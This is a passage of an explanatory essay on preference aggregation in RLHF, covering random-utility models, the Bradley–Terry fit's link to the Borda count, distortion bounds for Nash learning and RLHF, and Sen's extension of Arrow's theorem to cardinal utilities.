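A ranks above B in the first, second and fifth rows, which have a total probability of 14/21, or 2/3. Luce's formula gives 4/(4 + 2), which is also 2/3. The two accounts also agree on B versus C, A versus C, and the choice from all three.

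One annotator might have fixed utilities of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 for A, B and C (the logarithms of 4, 2 and 1), and add fresh Gumbel noise to each before choosing. Another might have no strengths of preference, only one of the six rankings at any given moment, with each ranking occurring in the proportion shown in the table. Nobody could tell the two annotators apart from their choices among these responses, however many were recorded. On each occasion, the second annotator has the kind of ranking that Arrow's theorem takes as input. Repeating the question gives more information about how often each ranking occurs, but none about the strength of preference at any moment.

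For three options, the choice probabilities from pairs and from the full menu determine how often each ranking occurs, with no assumption about the shape of the noise. The annotator chooses A over B with probability 2/3 but chooses A from all three with probability only 4/7. The difference, 2/21, is the probability of the ranking C, A, B, the only one in which A ranks above B but below C. Saito gives the general form of these subtractions, known as Block–Marschak polynomials. None of them can be negative if a random-utility model is correct, and Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that if none is negative, some random-utility model fits. A person who chose A more often after a third option was added to the menu would fail this test.

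The general random-utility model is too permissive to supply a scale. Suppose an annotator holds each of the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B a third of the time. The annotator then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 2/3, so no fixed utilities could order the three responses in a way that matches these choices. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) notes that random-utility models can fail even the weakest form of stochastic transitivity in this way, although many theorists regard all such models as describing a rational person.

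The usual assumption, that every option has independent noise from the same distribution, rules out such cycles and restricts the data considerably. The probabilities of the six possible rankings of three options have five free values, because they must add up to 1, whereas Luce's model has only two free ratios of strengths. Researchers can check whether choices obey the restriction, but the second annotator's choices would also pass every such check.

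In the example, A beats B as often as B beats C, so every model based on differences puts B halfway between A and C. For the second annotator, the same equality means only that two groups of rankings occur equally often. Choosing the Gumbel distribution sets the length of each step at 0.69 log-odds units. The assumption that the frequencies in the data measure distances therefore comes from the model, as does the exact length of most distances on a finite set.

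### Absolute and relative cardinality

Debreu's theorem removes the need to choose a link function when the set of options is rich, but it still assumes that choice probabilities depend on differences in utility. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) introduces a distinction that makes this dependence explicit. A utility function is absolutely cardinal if the data alone fix it up to the choice of zero and unit, and relatively cardinal if they do so only once someone has chosen a form of representation, such as differences or expected values.

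Scales based on differences are only relatively cardinal. To see why, replace every utility u with v = exp(u). Because exp(u(a) − u(b)) equals v(a)/v(b), the same choice probabilities now satisfy

p(a, b) ≥ p(c, d) exactly when v(a)/v(b) ≥ v(c)/v(d).

The functions u and v represent the data equally well, but changing the zero and unit of one cannot produce the other. In the Bradley–Terry model, u is the reward that RLHF developers use, and v is the strength that Zermelo assigned to chess players.

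The choice matters for averages. For example, the earlier annotator's rewards for C, B and A are 0, 2 and 3, while the corresponding strengths are 1, 7.4 and 20.1.

| | C | B | A | Step from C to B | Step from B to A | Average of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Strengths | 1 | 7.4 | 20.1 | 6.4 | 12.7 | 10.5 |

Both rows give a probability of 73% for A over B, 88% for B over C and 95% for A over C. But they disagree on whether B is better than a gamble that yields A or C with equal probability. On the scale of rewards, the gamble averages 1.5, which is less than B's 2. On the scale of strengths, it averages 10.5, which is more than B's 7.4. Squaring the rewards caused the same kind of reversal earlier, but here both rows fit the choice probabilities perfectly, so more comparisons between A, B and C would not help us choose between the scales.

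Changing the link function could not have reversed this result, because B lies above the halfway point, and so beats the even gamble, on every scale of differences that fits the annotator's choices. The link function does matter for other odds. A gamble that gives A with probability 75% beats B if B's position is 0.60 or 0.67 but loses if B's position is 0.90, and all three positions appeared in the earlier table.

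Differences may seem more natural than ratios, and Baccelli and Mongin see no harm in relying on them for some purposes. They think a relatively cardinal utility can still represent differences in preference if the underlying comparisons really concern such differences, but they deny that choice probabilities do. RLHF, however, averages rewards. Debreu's conditions don't involve averages, so the theorem gives no reason to average u rather than v.

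### Utilities from gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does supply utilities suited to averaging, because it starts from choices between gambles. If C has a utility of 0 and A has a utility of 1, we can find B's utility by offering a person a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability q and C otherwise. We vary q until the person is indifferent. The gamble's expected utility is q, so B's utility must also be q.

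The two scales give very different predictions for the annotator in the example. If the rewards are the right numbers to average, the annotator should be indifferent at q = 2/3, because 2 is two thirds of the way from 0 to 3. If the strengths are right, that point should be about q = 1/3, because 7.4 is about a third of the way from 1 to 20.1. Neither scale would be right if the annotator especially wanted to avoid C and refused to give up B unless the chance of A was at least 90%.

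Baccelli and Mongin show that utilities derived from gambles are also only relatively cardinal. The expected utility theorem starts from a ranking of gambles, and if expected utility E[u] reproduces that ranking, so does exp(E[u]). The function u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit only among utilities whose averages represent the person's preferences. This restriction does not matter for RLHF, because its training objective already contains an average.

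Economists have often treated the two kinds of scale as one, partly because comparisons of gambles look like comparisons of differences. Suppose someone prefers an even gamble on w and z to an even gamble on x and y. Then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(x) + ½u(y),

and rearranging gives u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z). It is tempting to conclude that the person prefers w to x more strongly than y to z. Baccelli and Mongin reject this step, following an argument that Luce and Howard Raiffa made in 1957. The axioms concern only choices between gambles, so without further assumptions the differences describe the person's attitude to risk.

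The mathematics of the two scales is also very similar. In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (online edition 2013), Debreu uses one geometrical result, about three families of parallel lines in a plane, to derive cardinal utility both from gambles and from random choice. But the two derivations use different observations, and the same person could meet both sets of conditions with a different scale for each.

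### Evidence that would connect the scales

Davidson and Marschak worked out what choices would have to look like for one scale to serve both purposes. Write ac for a gamble that yields a or c with equal probability. Their even-chance midpoint condition requires that

p(a, ac) = p(ac, c).

In other words, the person chooses a over the gamble as often as they choose the gamble over c. In the example, the gamble on A and C has an average reward of 1.5, which is 1.5 below A's reward and 1.5 above C's. If the Bradley–Terry formula extends to gambles and rewards are the right numbers to average, the annotator will choose A over the gamble 82% of the time and the gamble over C 82% of the time. If strengths are the right numbers to average instead, the figures are 66% and 91%.

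A slightly stronger condition, which Davidson and Marschak call the even-chance quadruple condition, links choices between sure options directly to choices between gambles. It implies that

p(a, b) ≥ p(c, d) exactly when p(ad, bc) ≥ ½.

The annotator chooses B over C more often than A over B. By this condition, the annotator should choose a guaranteed B over a 50-50 gamble between A and C at least half the time. Averaging rewards predicts that the annotator will choose B 62% of the time, and averaging strengths predicts 41%. About a hundred independent choices would normally be enough to distinguish the two predictions.

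For gambles with other odds, Ryan discusses a more general condition from the economist John Dagsvik, called Strong Independence. It applies when a person chooses a over b at least as often as c over d. If each of the four options is replaced with a gamble that yields that option with probability λ and some fifth option e otherwise, using the same λ and e throughout, the order of the two choice probabilities must stay the same. Dagsvik proved that this condition, together with Debreu's two conditions and a continuity condition, yields a single utility function whose differences order the choice probabilities and whose expected values order the gambles. Ryan proves that strong stochastic transitivity can replace the quadruple condition in this result.

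Even if Dagsvik's conditions held, they would not quite justify using log-odds as rewards. Under these conditions, the scale of differences is also the right one for averages, but the link function can be any increasing function. The log-odds must also add up, as in the tests of the Bradley–Terry model. If they do not, the fitted rewards are not a scale of differences, and their averages may rank gambles wrongly.

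Annotators would therefore have to compare mixtures of responses. For example, a developer could ask them whether they prefer a system that always gives B or one that gives A half the time and C the other half. Standard RLHF labels don't include such comparisons.

Davidson and Marschak tested some consequences of their theory on 17 Stanford students, who each made 319 choices between gambles for small sums of money. To produce even chances, the students rolled dice with one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the other three. In a pilot study, people who saw the same pair of gambles again almost always repeated their earlier choice, probably from memory, so nearly every estimated probability would have been 0 or 1. Davidson and Marschak therefore never showed a student the same pair twice. Since they could not then estimate any single choice probability, they counted cycles instead.

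They looked for cycles among gambles, such as choosing a over b, b over c and c over a, and for similar cycles among the utility differences that the choices implied. Random choice would produce an average of 19 cycles in 76 sets of three choices. If the choice probabilities obeyed strong stochastic transitivity and were otherwise spread evenly, the expected number would be 10.45. The students averaged 10.4 cycles among gambles and 10.7 among utility differences.

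These figures are strong evidence against random choice, but only indirect evidence for a common scale. Both tests used only choices between gambles, because the researchers excluded sure outcomes in case people like or dislike gambling for its own sake. The experiment therefore could not check whether how often people choose one sure outcome over another predicts their choices between gambles. RLHF relies on that connection when it averages rewards fitted to comparisons of definite texts.

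Ryan reviews later experiments, whose results are mixed. Ulrich Schmidt and Tibor Neugebauer gave 24 people the same 28 choices between gambles on three consecutive days. Expected utility's independence axiom requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when both are mixed with the same third gamble. Most violations of this axiom came from people who also changed their answers when a problem was repeated. This suggests that expected utility plus noise may describe such choices fairly well, though Ryan also cites studies with contrary evidence.

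Models based on differences do poorly when one gamble is slightly but plainly worse than the other in every respect, because people rarely choose the worse one. Suppose two gambles pay out on the same coin toss, one $10 and the other $10.01, and both pay nothing otherwise. Their expected utilities are almost equal, so a model with a smooth link function predicts that people will choose each about half the time. In practice, almost everyone takes the extra cent. A scale fitted to such choices would put the two gambles far apart, and averaging with that scale would greatly overstate what the cent is worth.

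## What does a reward model learn when many people's comparisons are pooled?

Suppose response A beats response B in 73 of 100 comparisons. If one annotator made all 100, the split shows how much that person wavers. If 100 annotators made one comparison each, it may mean that 73 of them would always choose A and 27 would always choose B. The Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward 0.99 higher than B's in both cases.

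Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. They illustrate its effect with two responses, A and B. In one population, everyone values A at 0, half the annotators value B at 3, and the other half value B at −1. Annotators choose B half the time, and its average utility is 1. In a second population, everyone still values A at 0, but half the annotators value B at 1 and the other half value it at −3. They also choose B half the time, but its average utility is −1. Even unlimited comparisons could not distinguish these populations, so no method that uses only comparisons can always identify the response with the higher average utility.

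Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitted rewards rank responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses, follow the same distribution for each response, and that distribution meets a mild condition. The assumption of a shared distribution resembles Thurstone's assumption of equal spreads, applied across people. It fails when some responses divide people more than others do.

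### Why the fit follows the Borda count

What the fit does in general follows from the training loss. Let p(x, y) be the share of comparisons between x and y that x wins, and let F be the logistic function. When the reward of x rises slightly, the loss from this pair changes at the rate F(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x, y), which is the predicted share minus the actual one. Suppose the data contain every pair equally often and each response can have any reward. At the lowest loss, the rates for x must add up to zero, so

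Σ F(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ p(x, y),

where both sums run over every response y other than x.

The right-hand side is the Borda score of x, the sum of its win rates against the other responses. Adding ½ to both sides, as if x had also tied with itself, makes the left-hand side equal to f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of F(t − r(y)) over all responses y, including x. The function f is the same for every x, and it increases because F does. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

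Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo's work on chess tournaments and say that several later authors rediscovered it. Those early authors assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. The proof doesn't need this assumption. It holds for any set of winning shares, including those produced by voters who each have a fixed ranking.

### Five people and three responses

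Suppose three people rank the responses A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, and everyone prefers B to C. A's Borda score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B's is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and C's is 0.4. The fitted rewards are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so training would favour B, although a majority prefers A to each of the others.

| Comparison | Share of the five people | Probability in the fitted model |
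|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model mispredicts the vote on every pair and reverses the majority between A and B, but it correctly predicts each response's total wins. Without C, the fit would match the vote between A and B exactly and put A's reward 0.41 above B's.

As in the earlier example with four candidates, the fit violates Arrow's independence condition. If the three people who rank A first move C above B, B's score falls to 0.8 and A leads with 1.2. The fit used only five rankings, the input that Arrow's theorem assumes, and it avoids his impossibility result only by giving up independence. B's original lead of 0.31 has a unit, but it doesn't measure how strongly any of the five people feel.

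B and C are next to each other in all five rankings, so C could be a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. Adding C to the data turns a win for A into a win for B. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-duplicates especially relevant to language models, which often produce the same answer in many wordings. The way developers sample and filter responses affects how many wordings enter the data, and can therefore change which answer gets the highest reward.

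The result also depends on how often each pair is compared. With the same five people and the same rankings, the fit puts A first if annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either with C. The Borda result therefore depends on equal sampling, and developers who sample pairs unequally are in effect choosing a different voting rule.

Siththaranjan and colleagues add that the Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. Suppose the last two people really rank the responses B, A, C. If they report this honestly, A beats B by 1.6 to 1.4. If they claim to prefer C to A, A's score falls to 1.2 and B wins.

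Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring options that many people find acceptable over options that fewer people strongly support. It tends to pick a compromise that few people strongly oppose, which can help when annotators disagree about values. Critics usually object that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

### A minority with a strong interest

Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is an AI assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. The company that runs it asks customers whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so RLHF trains the assistant to mention the grant less. This helps most customers slightly but seriously harms students who need the grant to afford college.

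Suppose that mentioning the grant raises utility by 10 for the 20% of students with low incomes and lowers it by 1 for the other 80%. The average gain is 1.2. If every student picks the answer they prefer, the answer with the grant wins 20% of comparisons and its learned reward is 1.39 lower than the other answer's. The reward would be just as low if mentioning the grant raised low-income students' utility by only 0.1.

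Noise in each student's choices would help only a little. If every student followed the Bradley–Terry model with these utilities, high-income students would choose the answer with the grant 27% of the time, which shows that their dislike of it is mild. Low-income students would choose it almost every time. The pooled share would be 42%, so the answer with the grant would still lose. A gain of 10 makes a student only slightly more likely to choose an answer than a gain of 5 does, because the probability cannot exceed 100%. Averaging the students' log-odds instead of their choices would preserve the full gain of 10, but it would require many answers from each student.

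The fit can rank responses wrongly even when a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. In another example from the same paper, A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C. Yet B's Borda score is 1.3 and A's is 1.2, so B gets a higher reward than A.

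Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they do not conclude that strong preferences should always count in full. The Borda count limits such people's influence, but it does so whether they want a college education or fanatically dislike something harmless.

They also tested pooling on real comparisons, using a dataset in which Anthropic's raters judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An AI model relabelled half of the data by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt would not indicate which criterion applied. The researchers then collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a system's safeguards), each pair containing a safe response and a harmful one. A reward model trained on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of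 pairs. The figure was 52.4% for a model trained on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

To address this, they estimate a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that hidden context is affecting the labels. When they scored each response by the bottom end of its range, one version of the method preferred the harmful response in 13.4% of pairs and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. The ranges make the disagreement visible, but using the bottom end is the developers' choice and doesn't follow from the comparisons.

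### Unanimous preferences

If everyone ranks A above B, A beats any third response at least as often as B does, and it also beats B. A's Borda score is therefore higher, so the unrestricted fit preserves unanimous preferences when every pair appears equally often. But a real reward model computes rewards from features, the numbers that represent text inside a language model, so it cannot set each response's reward independently.

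*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the best fit can contradict a preference that everyone shares. The construction starts with three responses and two features. A has the values (2, 1), B has (1, 1) and C has (0, 0). A majority gives both features equal weight and ranks the responses A, B, C. The minority dislikes the first feature, ignores the second, and ranks them C, B, A.

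The same majority decides every pair, so the Bradley–Terry fit spaces the three rewards evenly. With fitted weights w₁ and w₂, the reward increases by w₁ + w₂ from C to B and by w₁ from B to A. These increases are equal only if w₂ is zero, so the fitted reward gives no weight to the second feature, even though the majority values it.

We can extend the example by adding a near-copy of each response. D, the copy of C, has slightly less of the first feature than C, and its gain in the second feature is slightly larger than that loss. The majority prefers D to C because the gain outweighs the loss, and the minority prefers D because it has less of the feature they dislike. The near-copies hardly change the best weights, so the model gives D a lower reward than C even though everyone prefers D.

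Training does not correct the mistake because C and D have almost the same features. Changing the weights enough to put D first would barely reduce the loss on that pair and would increase the loss on the comparisons that divide the two groups. The rewards of C and D are also almost equal, so the example proves that the guarantee fails but does not show that the failure does much harm.

The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses. Ge and colleagues show that these losses also violate pairwise majority consistency. Under this condition, if the majority's preferences over all pairs form a ranking that some weighted sum of features can express, the fitted reward must produce that ranking.

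Their solution drops the loss function and builds the ranking one place at a time, using the Copeland rule, which scores each response by how many others it beats by majority. A response is eligible for first place if some weighted sum of features could rank it first without overruling a unanimous preference. The eligible response with the highest Copeland score takes first place, and the remaining places are filled in the same way. The procedure satisfies both conditions, but it outputs only a ranking, and many different sets of rewards would produce the same one.

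Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that a more flexible reward model can still violate unanimity, whether the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Their counterexamples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree d, they use d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. These particular counterexamples therefore do not apply to a model that is flexible enough for its data.

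Hollender and Kraiczy also look for a fix that changes the data but keeps the usual training method. They show that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, unanimity is restored in an idealised setting where the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, although pairwise majority consistency can still fail. They suggest that developers could get closer to this setting by selecting or reweighting comparisons. They also cite work by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, who reweighted the Bradley–Terry loss to protect it against near-duplicate responses.

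Greater flexibility can also expose inconsistencies in pooled preferences. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider pooled data in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two-thirds of comparisons. If a reward model's features cannot distinguish A from C, the model must give them the same reward and miss a real preference. If the features separate all three, no set of rewards can fit the cycle. The paper splits the excess loss into one part due to missing distinctions and another due to such inconsistencies. In experiments on three datasets of real preferences, the total excess loss was often lowest for features of intermediate detail. Training loss can therefore be low even when annotators disagree, because the features hide the disagreement.

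### Single labels and majority labels

The Borda result doesn't specify how the winning shares are produced, and some ways of collecting labels lead to a different voting rule. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines the case where exactly one person labels each pair. Every share is then 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score is the number of others it beats, which is its Copeland score. If one response wins all its comparisons, the fitted reward model ranks it first. Xiao and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice despite violating so many conditions from voting theory.

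The explanation is weaker than it sounds, because the majority on each pair is a single person. Suppose we choose one of the five people from the earlier example at random to label each pair. A wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time, although a majority of the five prefers it in each. B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same reward, even though all five people prefer B to C. A reward model that generalises across similar prompts will also combine labels from different people, so the share of labels favouring a response will again fall between 0 and 1.

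Developers can get a majority rule by asking several people about each pair and keeping only the majority's answer. Xiao and colleagues prove that the unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by the Copeland rule and respects unanimous preferences and consistent majorities. In the five-person example, A would win two comparisons, B one and C none. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems already reduce labels to majority votes before training.

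Arrow's theorem still applies to majority labels. The Copeland rule always gives a complete and transitive ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it must violate independence. It also discards the choice frequencies, the only possible source of cardinal information, so majorities of 51% and 99% produce the same label. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of the comparisons would become a single vote against the grant.

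### The cost in average utility

So far the fitted rewards have failed various conditions on rankings, but a failed condition does not tell us how much worse off people are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage directly. They assume that each person has a cardinal utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses x over y with probability

F(k(u(x) − u(y))),

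where F is again the logistic function. The number k is the inverse of the noise scale, so a higher k means more consistent choices, and it is the same for everyone. Distortion is the highest average utility that any model could achieve, divided by the average utility that a training method actually achieves, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that the method might deliver only half of what was possible. The bounds below assume unlimited comparisons.

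If the same person compared each pair many times, the log-odds would reveal their utilities up to a constant. Pooling destroys this information because F is curved. Suppose k is 4.6, so that a person picks the best possible response over the worst 99% of the time. A minority of 18.7% gives response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The other 81.3% give A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.1. The minority chooses A over any other response 99% of the time and the majority does so 39% of the time, so A wins 50% of the pooled comparisons. The other responses also split evenly against one another.

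A's average utility is 0.187 and every other response's is 0.081, yet the pooled data are the same as if everyone were indifferent. With many responses, no method can find A except by luck. Gölz and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that, when each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k)).

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly, without fitting a reward. It looks for a mixture of responses that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other mixture the model could produce. In the five-person example, it would always choose A, which beats both rivals. If three responses formed a symmetrical cycle, it would choose each a third of the time.

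The proof for Nash learning is short. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, straight lines can bound the curve F. For any x and y, the pooled probability that x beats y is at most

½ + k(L · U(x) − M · U(y)),

where U is average utility, L = 1/4 is the slope of F at zero, and M = (F(k) − ½)/k is its average slope between 0 and k. Let x come from the Nash mixture and y from the mixture with the highest average utility. The Nash mixture wins at least half the time, so L times its average utility must be at least M times the highest one. Its distortion is therefore at most L/M, which equals the bound above.

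RLHF does worse than Nash learning. If nothing limits how far training can move the model from the original, RLHF chooses the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is then at most the square of the bound for Nash learning. When people are very consistent in their choices, the distortion can reach at least about k, twice the figure for Nash learning.

| How often a person picks the best possible response over the worst | k | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a limit on movement |
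|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 99.995% | 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

Noisier choices give better guarantees. When k is small, F is nearly linear over the relevant range, so the pooled shares approximately measure differences in average utility. As choices become perfectly consistent, the bounds grow without limit and the guarantee disappears, as it does for the Borda count in the classical theory of voting without noise. The noise therefore carries information about how strongly people care, if it works the same way for everyone.

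The guarantee for RLHF no longer holds when training has to keep the model close to the original, as it does in practice. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a response C, which most people love. Most people also like A slightly and see no value in B, while a tiny minority values only B. A and B both almost always lose to C, but the minority's votes can give B slightly more wins than A, and so a higher reward. If the original model almost never produces C and must not change much, training can only shift the model between A and B, and it shifts the model toward B. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with k. If developers select the two responses in a pair jointly instead of drawing each independently, the distortion can be unbounded, even for a fixed k.

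Gölz and colleagues' exponential example depends on a large mismatch between the responses annotators compare and the ones the original model tends to produce. They leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in all these cases, which suggests that compressing pooled comparisons into a single reward accounts for much of the loss.

The calculation assumes that average utility is meaningful. Gölz and colleagues give everyone the same range of utilities and the same k, which makes one person's gain of 0.1 equal to another's. Pooled comparisons could not confirm this equality, since they do not even show whether a 73% share comes from people whose own choices vary or from people who disagree with each other.

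## Does Arrow's theorem stop applying once each person's utility is cardinal?

Suppose developers could learn every annotator's cardinal utility for every response, with no noise and no doubt about the link function. They would have much more information than the rankings that Arrow's theorem takes as input. But Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that cardinal utilities are not enough to avoid Arrow's result unless we can also compare one person's utilities with another's or give up another of Arrow's conditions.

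### Sen's framework

Sen studied rules that turn a profile, meaning one utility function for each person, into a group ranking. One rule ranks options by the sum of everyone's utilities. Another, called maximin, ranks them by the utility of whoever is worst off.

Suppose person 1 gives A, B and C utilities of 10, 6 and 0, and person 2 gives them 5, 10 and 0. B has the highest total, with 16 to A's 15. If we double person 1's utilities, A wins by 25 to 22. But cardinal utility has no fixed unit, so 20, 12 and 0 describe person 1's preferences just as well as 10, 6 and 0.

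An invariance condition specifies which changes to a profile leave its information the same, and requires the group ranking to stay the same under all of them. The more changes it allows, the less information a rule can use. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, sets out several such conditions, including these three:

| Condition | Changes that leave the information the same | What a rule can use |
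|---|---|---|
| Ordinal non-comparability | uᵢ becomes φᵢ(uᵢ), with a separate increasing function φᵢ for each person | Each person's ranking |
| Cardinal non-comparability | uᵢ becomes aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with a separate positive aᵢ and a separate bᵢ for each person | Also the relative sizes of one person's utility differences |
| Cardinal unit comparability | uᵢ becomes auᵢ + bᵢ, with the same positive a for everyone and a separate bᵢ for each person | Also the relative sizes of different people's utility differences |

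Adding utilities satisfies unit comparability. Moving one person's zero adds the same amount to every option's total, and changing the common unit multiplies every difference between totals by the same number, so neither changes how the options rank. But adding utilities violates cardinal non-comparability, because doubling person 1's utilities changed the winner. Averaging annotators' utilities has the same problem, since an average is the total divided by the number of annotators.

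Sen also restated Arrow's independence condition for utilities. The group's ranking of x and y may depend only on people's utilities for x and y, but it may use the numbers themselves and not just their order.

### Why separate scales bring back Arrow's result

Sen proved that no rule can satisfy cardinal non-comparability, the restated independence condition, and Arrow's other four conditions together. In a passage that Baccelli quotes, Sen concluded that cardinality alone does not seem to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

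Suppose person 1's utilities for x and y are 10 and 0 in one profile and 0.6 and 0.5 in another. Multiplying the first pair by 0.01 and adding 0.5 gives the second pair, so on a scale with no fixed zero or unit they contain the same information. The larger gap in the first profile therefore doesn't indicate a stronger preference.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give the general formula. To turn utilities u(x) and u(y) into any other pair w(x) and w(y) in the same order, use

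a = (w(x) − w(y)) / (u(x) − u(y)) and b = w(y) − a · u(y).

The multiplier a is positive because the order is the same in both pairs. If the person is indifferent between x and y, adding a constant is enough.

If each person orders x and y the same way in two profiles, we can rescale the utilities in the first, using a separate a and b for each person, so that everyone's utilities for x and y match those in the second. Cardinal non-comparability means that this rescaling doesn't change the group ranking. Independence means that the rescaled profile and the second profile must give the same group ranking of x and y. So the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how each person orders them. This is Arrow's original independence condition, so his theorem applies.

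Cardinal utility does contain information about strength of preference that survives rescaling, but only when there are at least three options. On every permitted scale, person 1's utility for B is 60% of the way from their utility for C to their utility for A. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, points out that independence rules out using this information to rank A and B, because it involves C.

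The Pell Grant example shows that cardinal utilities can still lack a common unit across people. Mentioning the grant raised average utility by 1.2, because 20% of students gained 10 and 80% lost 1. If we triple the utilities of the students who lost, the average falls by 0.4 instead. We could infer each student's utilities from their choices between gambles, but only up to a zero and a unit, so we still wouldn't know whether to triple anybody's numbers.

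If units of utility are comparable between people, Arrow's impossibility disappears. Roberts cites a 1977 theorem by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers: when only utility differences are comparable between people, the rules that meet Arrow's other conditions rank options by a weighted sum of utilities. Requiring the rule to treat everyone alike makes the weights equal.

### What scored voting assumes

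Arrow's original theorem does not apply to scored voting, in which voters give each option a number or a grade, as its supporters often point out. But Sen's theorem does apply if each voter's scores have their own zero and unit. Scored voting avoids both theorems only if a score means the same thing whichever voter gives it.

Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, argue that a scale needs an interpretation as well as a set of numbers. Their example is surveys in which people describe their health as excellent, very good, good, fair or poor. Researchers often code the answers 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, but if only the order of the grades matters, 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would be just as valid. Suppose one voter grades option X excellent, another grades it fair, and both grade option Y very good. When the scores are added, Y wins by 8 to 7 under the usual coding,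 but X wins by 12 to 8 under the other.

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki's method of majority judgment avoids this problem by ranking options by their median grade. To break a tie, it removes one median grade from each option and compares the medians of the remaining grades. Recoding the grades doesn't change the ranking as long as their order stays the same, so majority judgment avoids Arrow's result without cardinal utility. It does require "good" to mean the same thing from every voter, which is a comparison between people.

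Balinski and Laraki expect people who use the same grades to converge on a common understanding of them. Morreau and Weymark find this plausible but say it is hard to state precisely in a theory with no formal account of what the grades mean.

Developers who averaged annotators' ratings of how much better one response is than another would need a similar assumption, because one annotator's strongest rating may not represent as large a difference as another's, even if everyone uses the same eight-point scale.

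Voters may also grade options relative to one another, giving the best option on the list full marks and the worst zero. Adding or removing an option can then change a voter's scores for the others, even if the voter's opinion of them stays the same.

### Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1

Some rules adopt this kind of relative scoring deliberately. For each person, they set the worst option to 0 and the best to 1, and place the others in proportion:

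sᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − lowestᵢ) / (highestᵢ − lowestᵢ).

Adding up these scores is called relative utilitarianism. Multiplying someone's utilities by a hundred doesn't change the scores, so the rule satisfies cardinal non-comparability. It also respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, so by Sen's theorem it must violate independence.

The table applies the rule to the two people from the earlier example, then raises person 1's utility for C from 0 to 5.

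| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, utilities 10, 6, 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Person 2, utilities 5, 10, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Person 1, utilities 10, 6, 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| New total, with person 2 unchanged | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 |

Raising C switches the winner from B to A, although nobody's utility for A or B has changed. It halves person 1's range, which doubles their normalised preference for A over B from 0.4 to 0.8, while person 2's opposite preference stays at 0.5.

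The same thing can happen when developers normalise annotators' scores. If person 1 finds response C terrible, the difference between their normalised scores for A and B is small, and replacing C with a mediocre response makes that difference larger. How much an annotator's opinion of A and B counts therefore depends on which other responses were in the batch. Dividing by the standard deviation of an annotator's scores instead of the range has a similar effect.

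Normalisation is meant to correct for differences in how annotators use the scale. One annotator may give scores between 4 and 6 while another uses the whole range from 0 to 10, even if they feel equally strongly. But the first annotator may instead care less, and normalising would then exaggerate that person's preferences. We cannot tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

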